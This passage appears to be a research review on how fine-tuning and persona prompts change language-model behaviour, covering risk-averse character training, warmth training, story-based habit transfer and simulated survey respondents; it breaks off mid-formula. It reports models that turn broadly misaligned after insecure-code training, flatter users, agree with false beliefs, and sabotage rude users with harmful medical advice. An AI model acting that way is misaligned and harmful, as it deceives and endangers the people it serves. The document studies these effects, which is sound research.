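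The method works on a larger model and appears to go somewhat deeper than imitation. But ordinary fine-tuning used only 300 examples per persona, which may explain part of the difference. Both versions also had a persona prompt during the tests, so the results don't describe a new default assistant. The test only works on a character with beliefs that are plainly false today. A warmer assistant has no such beliefs, so researchers would need another way to measure how deep its warmth is.

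Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, chose a trait that is both subtle and measurable. They wanted AI agents to be moderately cautious with resources, on the theory that such an agent would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on rebellion. They defined the right amount of caution with the formula

*u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−0.01*x*),

where *u* is the value that the agent places on *x* dollars. By this formula, a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth −100 ln(0.5*e*⁻¹ + 0.5), or about $38. The agent should therefore prefer a certain $40 to the coin flip, but prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. An agent that always takes the certain money is a caricature of caution, and the formula marks it as wrong.

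Dhoot and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. They replaced the separate teacher with a frozen copy of the student that had the constitution in its prompt, so another model's habits could not carry over into the character. Both Gemma models learned to choose almost as the prompted teacher did, while the Qwen models improved much less. In all four models, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for particular situations.

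The larger Gemma model was nevertheless too cautious every time on gambles close to the point of indifference, although the example constitution includes the statement "I am risk-averse, not timid". A researcher who had checked only whether the model became more cautious would have counted this result as a complete success.

Training for less time does not reliably produce a milder result. The Gemma models changed little over the first two million tokens or so, then quickly became cautious. A developer who stopped early might see no character at all, then get too much after training a little longer.

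General knowledge barely changed, with average scores on a revised version of MMLU staying within 1.5 percentage points of the originals. But in all four models, training for caution unintentionally increased the preference for immediate rewards over larger delayed ones.

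## Fine-tuning that spreads: unsafe advice, flattery, warmth and story characters

Fine-tuning often has side effects, like the impatience that came with Dhoot and colleagues' training for caution. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. Researchers' usual explanation is that the model has started to play a villain. That fits the first experiments well, but in later ones, fine-tuning on flattery, stories about helpful people or kind words also changed behaviour broadly.

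### How a villain became the explanation

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests paired with insecure code. The answers didn't mention the security holes. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including the suggestion to hire a hitman, which Maiya and colleagues found cartoonish.

A malicious character explains all of these answers with one assumption. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues treats fine-tuning data as evidence about what kind of persona the assistant is. In Bayesian terms,

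P(*c* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *c*) P(*c*),

where *c* is a character and *D* is the training data. An honest, competent programmer would rarely hide a security hole in an answer, while a saboteur would do it often. Even weak evidence adds up quickly. If a saboteur were only twice as likely as the default assistant to write each answer, ten independent answers would multiply the odds in the saboteur's favour by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

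Carelessness could explain insecure code, but not advice about hitmen. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence for malice as the explanation when they looked for features in GPT-4o's activations that changed with this kind of training. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made an ordinary model misaligned, and steering away from it made a misaligned model behave better.

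The villainous persona may still result partly from the choice of training data. *Story Imprinting* cites another experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on archaic bird names moved models towards a nineteenth-century persona. If narrow data can produce a persona like that, the mechanism doesn't require malice, and insecure code may simply be data that points to a malicious author.

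### Unsafe advice and flattery

The models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained don't sound theatrical. Their unsafe persona tells a beginner skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip protective gear. Their sycophantic persona agrees with a user who wants to answer a legal threat by sending the other company all his confidential information. Both personas give advice too extreme to count as subtle variations, but they sound much more like an assistant than a cartoon villain.

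The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the unsafe persona, they trained on medical or extreme-sports advice and tested each version on five other topics, giving ten topic pairs. For the sycophantic persona, they trained on legal or medical advice and tested on four other topics, giving eight pairs. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings so that some versions learned the persona thoroughly and others hardly at all.

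For each pair, they compared the rate of bad answers inside the training topic, *p*ᵢₙ, with the rate outside it, *p*ₒᵤₜ. The two rates followed approximately

Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) = α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ).

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹, the probit transform, reverses this. The transform turns a rate of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. It stretches the ends of the scale, where a change of one percentage point is harder to achieve. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour rises outside the topic as the model learns it inside the topic.

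Surprisingly, different models mostly fell on the same line. Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, moved a model along the line without changing its slope much. In the largest model, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across these settings. These methods therefore reduce unsafe cooking advice mainly by reducing how much of the medical habit the model learns.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that updating only three consecutive layers was a better remedy for unsafe advice. Training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten topic pairs, and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within single models. For instance, the slope from medical advice to DIY was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

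A shallower slope does not always mean less spread, though. The rates below use those two slopes and the same invented intercept, α = −0.6.

| Unsafe answers inside the topic | Outside it, early layers (β = 0.63) | Outside it, late layers (β = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 90% | 58% | 45% |

Late-layer training seems to help here only once the model gives unsafe answers inside the topic more than half the time. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared early- and late-layer versions that had learned the habit equally well, late-layer training reduced unsafe answers outside the topic by a median of only 2 percentage points. Among versions with at least 50% unsafe answers inside the topic, the median reduction was 28 points.

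For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Both lines lay close to *p*ₒᵤₜ = *p*ᵢₙ, so a model that flattered users on 60% of legal questions would flatter them on about 60% of financial ones. A developer who tested the remedy only on unsafe advice could have adopted it as a general safeguard and still released an assistant that flattered users across topics.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily, so the model treats every topic like the one it trained on. The difference could also come from the test questions. All the sycophancy questions came from one earlier project, and the published examples for law and medicine both begin with a named user stating a mistaken belief. For the unsafe persona, a language model separately wrote the questions on four of the six topics. The sycophancy tests may therefore have been more similar to their training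 data in everything except subject.

Comparing two personas can't show which difference between them matters. Harmfulness is probably not the one, because one model showed the same dependence on layers when it learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages as it did with unsafe advice. That makes sycophancy the exception and unsafe advice the more ordinary case. How the persona is set also matters, since steering the same model towards unsafe advice produced no consistent trend in slope from early to late layers.

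### Two scores for one prediction

The line is useful only if it predicts what a new model will do. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models, predicted the fifth, and repeated this for every pair of model and topic. The median *R*² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, so sycophancy looks far more predictable.

In percentage points, the two were almost equally predictable. The median error was 9.9 points for sycophancy and 10.1 for unsafe advice. The gap in *R*² arises because

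*R*² = 1 − Σ(*z* − *ẑ*)² / Σ(*z* − *z̄*)²,

where *z* is the transformed rate, *ẑ* is its predicted value and *z̄* is its average for the held-out model. The denominator is the variation there was to predict. Sycophancy outside the topic rises almost one for one with sycophancy inside it, so its rates probably cover a wider range, and the same error looks smaller by comparison. In one extreme case, a model's unsafe cooking advice barely changed between versions, and *R*² fell to −6.81 although the error was only 14.3 points. This is the same problem that wide and narrow panels cause for correlations.

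How many answers count as unsafe also depends on the judge's instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored 547,156 answers with the stricter instructions that Betley and colleagues had used for emergent misalignment, and the share labelled unsafe fell from 25.4% under their own judge to 4.3%. The difference between early and late layers appeared under both standards. But a test designed to find a misaligned model would have missed about five in six of the answers that gave unsafe advice.

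### Stories about helpful people

In the experiments so far, the assistant gave the bad answers during training. *Story Imprinting* tests whether the assistant also picks up habits from human characters in stories. The researchers had a language model write a dialogue between two people and then add narration around it. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with one of these, which average 500 to 1,000 words.

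The first experiment used a character who gives good advice until somebody insults him, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which contained this sabotage. Another model then played users asking for advice on subjects such as medicine and home safety. When the users stayed polite, the model trained on the sabotage stories never gave harmful advice. When they turned rude partway through, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone.

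Part of that effect could come from the assistant giving in to an angry user. To check, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, the user mentions a severe reaction to a painkiller, insults the assistant's writing and asks which of two other painkillers to take. After training on 2,000 sabotage stories, the model recommended the dangerous option in 8.4% to 64.4% of answers, depending on the scenario. With 100 stories, the rate stayed near zero. Training on 2,000 stories therefore clearly taught the model to sabotage users, but the evidence that 100 stories did so depends on the looser test.

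The second experiment is closer to a subtle variation, because the trait never appears in anything the character says. In the stories, a helper gives correct advice about spreadsheets, but his fingers pause over the keys. The researchers removed stories that stated his preference openly and trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on the rest. They then had it choose between spreadsheet tasks and comforting people.

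| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Stories full of hints changed the model's choices by up to 30 points, and the change carried over to tasks that weren't in the stories. In GPT-4.1, the helper who liked spreadsheets had a similar effect, raising the rate of choosing spreadsheets from 24% to 67%. But neutral stories also moved that model well away from spreadsheets, so some of a character's apparent influence can come from training on stories of any kind.

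### Which characters the assistant copies

The researchers then compared helpful, polite characters with a rival kind, such as dismissive helpers. Each kind had its own harmless quirk, called a tracer. When somebody said "don't", one kind began talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind, half of them with the tracer, and measured which quirk the assistant picked up. They repeated every experiment with the bees and crows swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

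A tracer is a clever measure because it has no moral content. If the assistant copied harmful advice less often than good advice, its safety training could be the reason, but that training would not obviously make it favor either bees or crows.

In all five pairings, the assistant more often adopted the quirk of the character who resembled it, which the researchers call the affinity effect. They used the same method to compare characters from elite and non-elite universities, this time in GPT-4.1, with otters and octopuses as the tracers.

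| Pair of characters | Tracer of the first | Tracer of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and dismissive | about 50% | about 10% |
| Helper and polite help-seeker | about 30% | about 20% |
| Elite and non-elite university | 49.6% | 21.7% |

The other three rivals (a sarcastic helper, a saboteur and a peer who both asks and answers questions) had effects between those in the first two rows. The size of the affinity effect therefore depends on which rivals are in the panel. The gap would have been 40 points with only the dismissive rival and 10 with only the help-seeker.

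The university result is the most surprising. The researchers wrote the stories with a blank for the university and filled it in at the end, so the characters differed only in details such as the name on a sweatshirt or a cup. Such small differences don't make a caricature, yet the gap was 28 points. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on characters who argued about whether to help people alive today or protect future generations. When the elite characters favoured future generations, 54.8% of the model's free answers did too, compared with 21.1% when those characters favoured people alive today.

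Each short story mentions the university five to eight times, so a single detail such as a sweatshirt might have much less effect. Another possible explanation is that the model gives more weight to prestigious sources. The researchers doubt this because earlier work found that a source's credibility hardly affected which claims a model learned to treat as true, though that work did not use rival characters.

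### When the assistant becomes sarcastic

If resemblance matters, changing the assistant's character should change whose quirk it shows. The researchers tested this by adding a system prompt to the models they had already trained. With a sarcastic prompt, the model trained on helpful and sarcastic characters switched to the sarcastic character's quirk. A dismissive prompt brought out the dismissive rival's quirk, and also the sarcastic rival's. Each model had therefore learned both characters' quirks, and the persona determined which one appeared.

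The paper's main text reports a reversal for the saboteur persona too, but its appendix describes the effect as weaker and mostly a loss of the helpful character's quirk. A prompted saboteur still sounds like a confident expert, which may keep it close to the helpful character. The cleanest reversals came from the personas with the most obvious manner, so anyone who tested only those would overestimate how reliably a prompt can switch a learned habit.

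The researchers also trained the model on a new rival who was helpful but sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. Then they prompted the model to show one, two or all three of these features. The rival's quirk became more common as they added features, in either order, and was dominant once there were two. With all three, the regular helper's quirk almost vanished.

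This is good evidence that influence depends on the degree of resemblance, but each step adds an obvious feature. A French sentence at the end of every reply is about as easy to spot as a pirate persona's "arr". The starting condition also had no prompt, while the prompts for one and two features forbade the missing ones, so the first step changed more than one thing.

The villain explanation doesn't easily account for these results, because no well-known character in a model's pre-training data is helpful, polite and apt to mention bees when someone says "don't". *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that a model links a behaviour to its internal state at the moment of the trigger, and repeats the behaviour when a later state is similar enough. If so, a helpful character with one bad habit could be more dangerous in training data than an obvious villain. A saboteur competing with a helpful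 character did lose, but its quirk was unrelated to sabotage, so the experiment doesn't show how far its malice would spread.

The stories are also far more concentrated than real training data. Simple quirks persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat, but in a base model the affinity effect became much weaker when they mixed in text resembling pre-training data.

### Training a model to be warm

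Companies want their models to be warm, and the training data for warmth can be harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else changes when a model learns to be warm. They first released the study in July 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. The rewriting instructions, which appear in the paper's first version, are quite restrained. They forbid emojis, limit filler words and ask for sincere reassurance like a trusted friend's. They also ask for "acknowledging and validating their feelings", which is close to validating the user's beliefs.

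Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on these answers. They measured warmth with a score based on whether a text is more likely to follow "My friend said" or "The stranger said", and human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer. The models still presented themselves as AI assistants, so this is a much smaller change than turning them into villains or pirates, although warmth in nearly every answer is more than a slight change.

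The researchers asked each original and each warm model 500 questions from each of three tests (general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine) and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide to the effect on ordinary questions.

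The gap between warm and original models depended on what the user said.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

For example, a user who was feeling down said he thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected him, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed.

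### The cold control

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches. To separate this effect from the effect of warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions.

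That is strong evidence that neither the conversations nor the training procedure alone caused the errors. The shorter length of warm answers doesn't explain the effect either, since adjusting for it reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking the three models to be warm in a system prompt also caused errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The control did not include the two smallest models, where fine-tuning is most likely to do general damage, and the warm version of Llama-8B did lose 8.6 points on MMLU. Cold answers may also be more direct than warm ones, which leaves less room for a comforting falsehood, so directness rather than coldness could explain some of the difference.

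The experiment also doesn't show what a small increase in warmth would do. Ibrahim and colleagues saved versions from earlier in training, but they mainly compared the original models with models trained on the data twice, when the warmth scores were already levelling off.

### Warmth or forgetting?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues made the most direct criticism in October 2026, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the errors come mainly from training on chat data that differ from the test questions. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained each of three models of about 8 billion parameters twice, once on warm answers and once on the original answers. Averaged over the three models, scores changed as follows.

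| Test | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training without warmth did about as much harm as training with it, which is a serious objection for small models. But the general-knowledge average combines opposite results. Warm training was 4 points worse than neutral training in both Llama and Qwen, and 9 points better in DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, that test would have supported Ibrahim and colleagues.

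The tests also left less room for warmth to do harm. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception tests, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had asked for free answers. A model that only picks an option writes no text that could lead it to agree with the user. On the separate sycophancy test, the original models resisted the user's view only 3.7% to 6.4% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them more sycophantic.

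Forgetting alone does not easily explain the cold control, because the cold models were trained on the same conversations and did not consistently get worse. Both findings can be true if any such training harms small models while larger ones are harmed mainly by training for warmth. Running the neutral control on Llama-70B and GPT-4o, with free-form answers and mistaken users, would settle much of the dispute.

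Another experiment by Shi and colleagues supports part of the original claim. They made a smaller training set with questions like those in the tests, and gave it either uniformly warm answers or answers whose tone suited the task, such as firm ones for users seeking agreement. This time, warm training left most of the factual scores nearly unchanged. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, it lowered honesty by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. For all three, the version trained on varied tones scored higher than the warm one. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

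Shi and colleagues also come closest to measuring slight warmth. They gave GPT-4o-mini four prompts, ranging from one that avoided emotional language to one that put emotional connection first. The model's score on school mathematics fell with each warmer prompt, from 91.5% to 84.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, a detailed warmth prompt raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved the score on medical reasoning. Results from a single model or subject would therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether warmth is safe.

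Results for prompted agreeableness are also mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, but in most models, taking on a persona reduced sycophancy compared with having none. A real trend across characters can therefore still mislead a developer who starts from the default assistant, which may not fit that trend.

### Would villains have predicted it?

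The warm models would have passed the tests in a typical study of villains, which measure harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that they refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on MMLU. Jailbreak tests may give a different result. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, and examines whether the way researchers construct the data is the cause. But even a jailbreak test wouldn't show whether a model agrees with a sad user's false belief about the shape of the Earth.

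The villain explanation does contain a more general idea that applies to warmth. If traits occur together in human writing, training a model on one may bring along the others. Ibrahim and colleagues used this reasoning to predict their result, drawing on research showing that people soften the truth to protect a relationship. A developer who knew about emergent misalignment could have expected side effects from warmth, but working out which ones requires knowing how warm people behave, which can't be learned from villains.

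An exaggerated flatterer would have been a better guide to the warm models, since it shares their fault. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained their flatterer on answers that endorsed false beliefs, while the warm models learned from answers whose facts were meant to stay the same, so a developer who checked the warm data for bad advice would have found little to remove.

The cold models were unsympathetic but not malicious, and they gave more accurate advice than the warm ones. A researcher who only compared villains with the default assistant might instead conclude that more warmth makes a model safer, because many villains are both cold and malicious.

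## Simulated ordinary people

Researchers also ask language models to play ordinary people, such as survey respondents, customers and voters. They use the answers to try out questionnaires or to test software before real customers use it. A model can respond with a caricature even when the description, such as "an 80-year-old" or "a conservative", contains no exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues designed their measure of caricature for such personas and tested it on GPT-4.

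### Individuation and exaggeration

For a conservative persona and the topic of health, the measure needs three sets of 100 forum comments. In the first, the model writes about health as a conservative. In the second, it writes about health as "a person", which shows what it writes on the topic when the speaker could be anyone. In the third, it writes as a conservative with no topic given, which shows what it writes for that persona when the comment could be about anything.

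Individuation measures how accurately a classifier can tell the conservative's comments on health from those by "a person". If the accuracy is about 50%, the persona has made no detectable difference and there is no caricature. High accuracy doesn't prove caricature, because real conservatives may have distinctive views on some topics.

Exaggeration is the extent to which the comments resemble the persona's usual talk instead of a reply on the topic. Cheng and colleagues find the words that distinguish the second set from the third and turn them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Subtracting the average topic word from the average persona word gives an axis. They then compute

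exaggeration = (*c* − *c*ₜ) / (*c*ₚ − *c*ₜ),

where *c* is the average cosine between the axis and the conservative's comments on health, *c*ₜ is the same average for "a person" on health, and *c*ₚ is the average for the conservative with no topic. A score of 0 means that the conservative discusses health as anyone would, and 1 means that the topic might as well not have been there. With invented values of *c*ₜ = −0.1, *c*ₚ = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

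The classifier recognised every group more often than chance. In simulated interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for every group, so only exaggeration could distinguish the groups from each other. In forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The top five in interviews were the same, except that 80-year-olds replaced Black personas. Men and women were among the least caricatured.

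GPT-4's exaggeration also depended on the topic, and was greatest on broad, uncontroversial subjects such as health, relationships and finance, and least on specific ones. When Cheng and colleagues narrowed the topic of health step by step, exaggeration fell. A vague question may leave the model with little to discuss except the persona. A researcher can therefore make the same persona look more or less like a caricature by choosing different questions.

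A low exaggeration score does not rule out stereotypes. GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner when asked to write a woman's comment on no particular topic, yet its simulations of women scored low. The score is also a fraction of each persona's own distance from the topic, so equal scores for two groups can represent changes of different sizes.

### Dutch respondents and American voters

Newer models do not always respond to a demographic label with a stereotype. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 information about real members of a Dutch survey panel. The models predicted how those people had answered later questions.

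On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT 5.4 chose a respondent's actual answer 47.8% of the time with no information about the person. Thirty-four background facts raised this to 50.7%, and a written profile together with the person's most relevant earlier answers raised it to 53.1%. The overall distribution of answers improved more, with its distance from the human distribution (0 means identical) falling from 0.530 to 0.306.

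Accuracy was similar across genders and age groups, but the models did best on questions that most people answer alike and on respondents with common answer patterns, and worst on unusual respondents. They also failed to recover the groups of like-minded respondents in the human data. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and background information scored between 0 and 0.011 on these questionnaires, and the twelfth scored 0.133. This pattern looks more like a tendency to give the typical answer than stereotyping by age or gender.

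Political personas can fail in the opposite way. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built simulated voters from a large American election survey and let them share posts and follow each other on an artificial social network. The survey asks people to rate parties, politicians and organisations from 0 to 100. As in earlier simulations, the researchers turned ratings of 90 or more into statements that the voter loves something and ratings of 10 or less into statements that the voter hates it. Ratings in between produced no statement, so this step kept only strong feelings.

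With the full personas, the network became almost completely segregated by party. The researchers then removed the love and hate statements, the party identification and the past vote, one after another. The voters still had an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of issues they considered important. Ties between the parties became much more common and approached the levels on real Twitter networks, where one study of American legislators found that 21.5% of connections crossed party lines. Removing the same statements only from the biographies that other simulated users could see had little effect.

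Researchers, models and judges can each introduce caricature, and here the researchers and the model may both have contributed. A survey records people's political opinions when somebody asks for them, but a persona prompt repeats those opinions before every action. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the model treats each opinion as an instruction. Adding non-political interests to the personas did not reduce polarisation. The shorter personas produced a more realistic number of cross-party ties, but this does not prove that they were accurate, because no version matched all the real-world benchmarks.

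### Many descriptions, few characters

A simulated population can also be unrealistic even if each persona seems convincing. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "persona collapse" for cases where a model receives many different descriptions but produces only a few kinds of behaviour. They had eight models fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire as 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes. They then used three measures to compare the answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

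- Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close other humans are.
- Clustering is about 0.5 for randomly scattered answers and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps.
- Complexity estimates how many independent ways the answers vary among neighbours.

The last column below gives the standardised difference *d* between personas described as high and low in a trait, averaged over the five traits.

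| Population | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity | High–low gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

No model came close to the human population on all three measures. MiniMax-M2-Her looked excellent on the two measures other than coverage, but its varied answers were mostly unlike those of real people. CoSER-Llama-8B, which was trained on literary characters, chose the middle option for 83.7% of the questionnaire items. The Llama model it was built from had a coverage of 0.47, so training on fictional characters seems to have made CoSER-Llama-8B worse at playing a varied population.

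Some of the clumping may come from the prompts, because each persona was low, neutral or high in a trait, while people can be anywhere in between. The invented personas also combined attributes more freely than they combine in real people. But Qwen3-32B's answers still split into separate clusters when it received profiles of the 2,058 real people.

The models that followed their descriptions most faithfully also exaggerated most. Every model whose trait scores correlated above 0.9 with the assigned levels had a high–low gap (*d*) of more than 6. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between groups of people, where a gap of 2 counts as huge. That comparison is too harsh, because the groups here differ by design in the trait being measured. For a trait that follows a bell curve, comparing the top third of people with the bottom third gives a gap of about 4.1. Qwen3-32B's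 gap of 13.7 is still far larger. Since averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, a gap that large implies that simulated people within each group typically differed by no more than about 0.3 points.

The same models often left out other attributes. In free self-introductions, they mentioned a persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. On 131 moral scenarios, the assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers, unlike with the segregated voters. Models may exaggerate only what the task makes relevant, as Claude Opus did with the librarian, but the two studies used different prompts and models.

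Collapse also depends on the task. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but used the narrowest range of answers on the moral scenarios, where CoSER-Llama-8B used the widest. Xiao and colleagues mostly tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Longer descriptions may not help. In the models that Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, personas became less distinct as their descriptions grew more complex.

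### Losing the middle of the scale

da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, tested a small and carefully balanced panel. They combined two genders, two income levels, two political orientations and three personality types into 24 personas. Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion parameters that can interpret images, played each of them 50 times and rated 50 city photographs from negative to positive on a five-point scale.

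| Who rated the photographs | Two extreme ratings | Three middle ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Model without a persona | 65–66% | 34–35% |
| Model with personas | 77.8% | 22.2% |

Most of the shift towards the extremes appeared even without a persona. Without one, the model chose "neutral" about as often as people did, but "slightly negative" and "slightly positive" together made up only about 10% of its ratings, compared with about 44% of people's. Adding personas further reduced the share of ratings in the middle of the scale. The size of this further reduction is uncertain because the prompt without a persona also included an instruction to be impartial and objective, which may have encouraged neutral ratings.

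Income had the largest effect of the four attributes. On a scale from −2 to +2, low-income personas rated streets −0.32 on average and high-income personas −0.04. Men and women both averaged −0.18, and progressives and conservatives differed by only 0.10. If personas mainly differ in whether they find a street slightly unpleasant or neutral, a model that rarely uses those ratings can't show the difference.

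The income effect was small (*r* = 0.071). Its *p*-value of about 10⁻⁷⁷ is less informative because the calculation treats almost 60,000 ratings as independent, when there were only 24 personas and 50 photographs.

The personas also did not make the model's ratings of the photographs more accurate. On the five-point scale, agreement with human ratings was 0.43 for five runs without a persona and 0.31 for the 1,200 personas combined, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

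### Customers who leave things out

Some ordinary characters are recognisable by what they leave out. A busy customer, for example, doesn't apologise, hedge or ask for reassurance as an anxious one does. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had ten models play eight kinds of customer in conversations with automated service agents. One version of each persona used adjectives and sample phrases. The other specified how often the customer should use features such as hedges, questions and capitals, and included rules against sounding like an assistant.

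The researchers measured each conversation's style by its short sequences of text characters and compared every pair of conversations. Their main score is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas, so 0.5 should mean the personas are indistinguishable. The detailed instructions raised the score from 0.449 to 0.636 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.565 to 0.670 for Claude Opus 5. Gemini and Gemma models scored below 0.5 with both versions of the instructions.

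The following table covers the conversations under the detailed instructions. For each persona, it gives the average similarity among its own conversations minus their average similarity to other personas' conversations.

| Customer | GPT-5-mini | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious inquirer | +0.166 | +0.214 |
| Methodical researcher | +0.120 | +0.112 |
| Technophobe | +0.087 | +0.165 |
| Frustrated complainer | +0.026 | +0.027 |
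| Busy multitasker | −0.021 | −0.045 |
| Tech-savvy expert | −0.047 | −0.022 |

Personas defined by the markers they add separated best. The busy multitasker and the tech-savvy expert, whom the instructions define mostly by the absence of markers, scored at or below zero in every model. The complainer, though dramatic, separated only slightly.

The problem may lie more in the measure than in the acting. Both models in the table closely followed the instructions about message length, so their busy customers probably did write short messages. But a short conversation contains few character sequences for the method to match, even when it is compared with another conversation by the same customer.

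The design also seems to push the score below 0.5 when personas have no effect. Each persona went through the same five scenarios with a given agent, apparently once each. Two conversations by the same persona therefore always covered different scenarios, while two by different personas sometimes shared a scenario, which would make them more alike. This could explain why Gemini scored below chance, and it means a value slightly under zero in the table doesn't prove that a persona had no style.

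Many subtle variations on an assistant also consist partly of leaving things out. A less flattering assistant omits compliments, and a more concise one omits introductions. Researchers who measure style by counting the features present in a response could easily conclude that such a change failed.

### Fifty-seven ordinary attributes

The studies so far test whether a persona has the intended effect. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an effect measured in one setting can predict the effect in another. Its 57 attributes, none of them theatrical, include age, sleep quality, risk tolerance, religious belief and hobbies, and are written as plain statements such as "You accept moderate risk."

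The model reads one statement and a situation, then chooses between answers A and B. An attribute's effect is the change in the log-odds of A (the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) when one value of the attribute replaces another, such as high risk tolerance instead of low. An increase of 1 would raise A's probability from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

Zhou and colleagues measured these effects in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and a version with further training as an assistant. The simplest prediction for the trained version is

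*ŷ* = *gx*,

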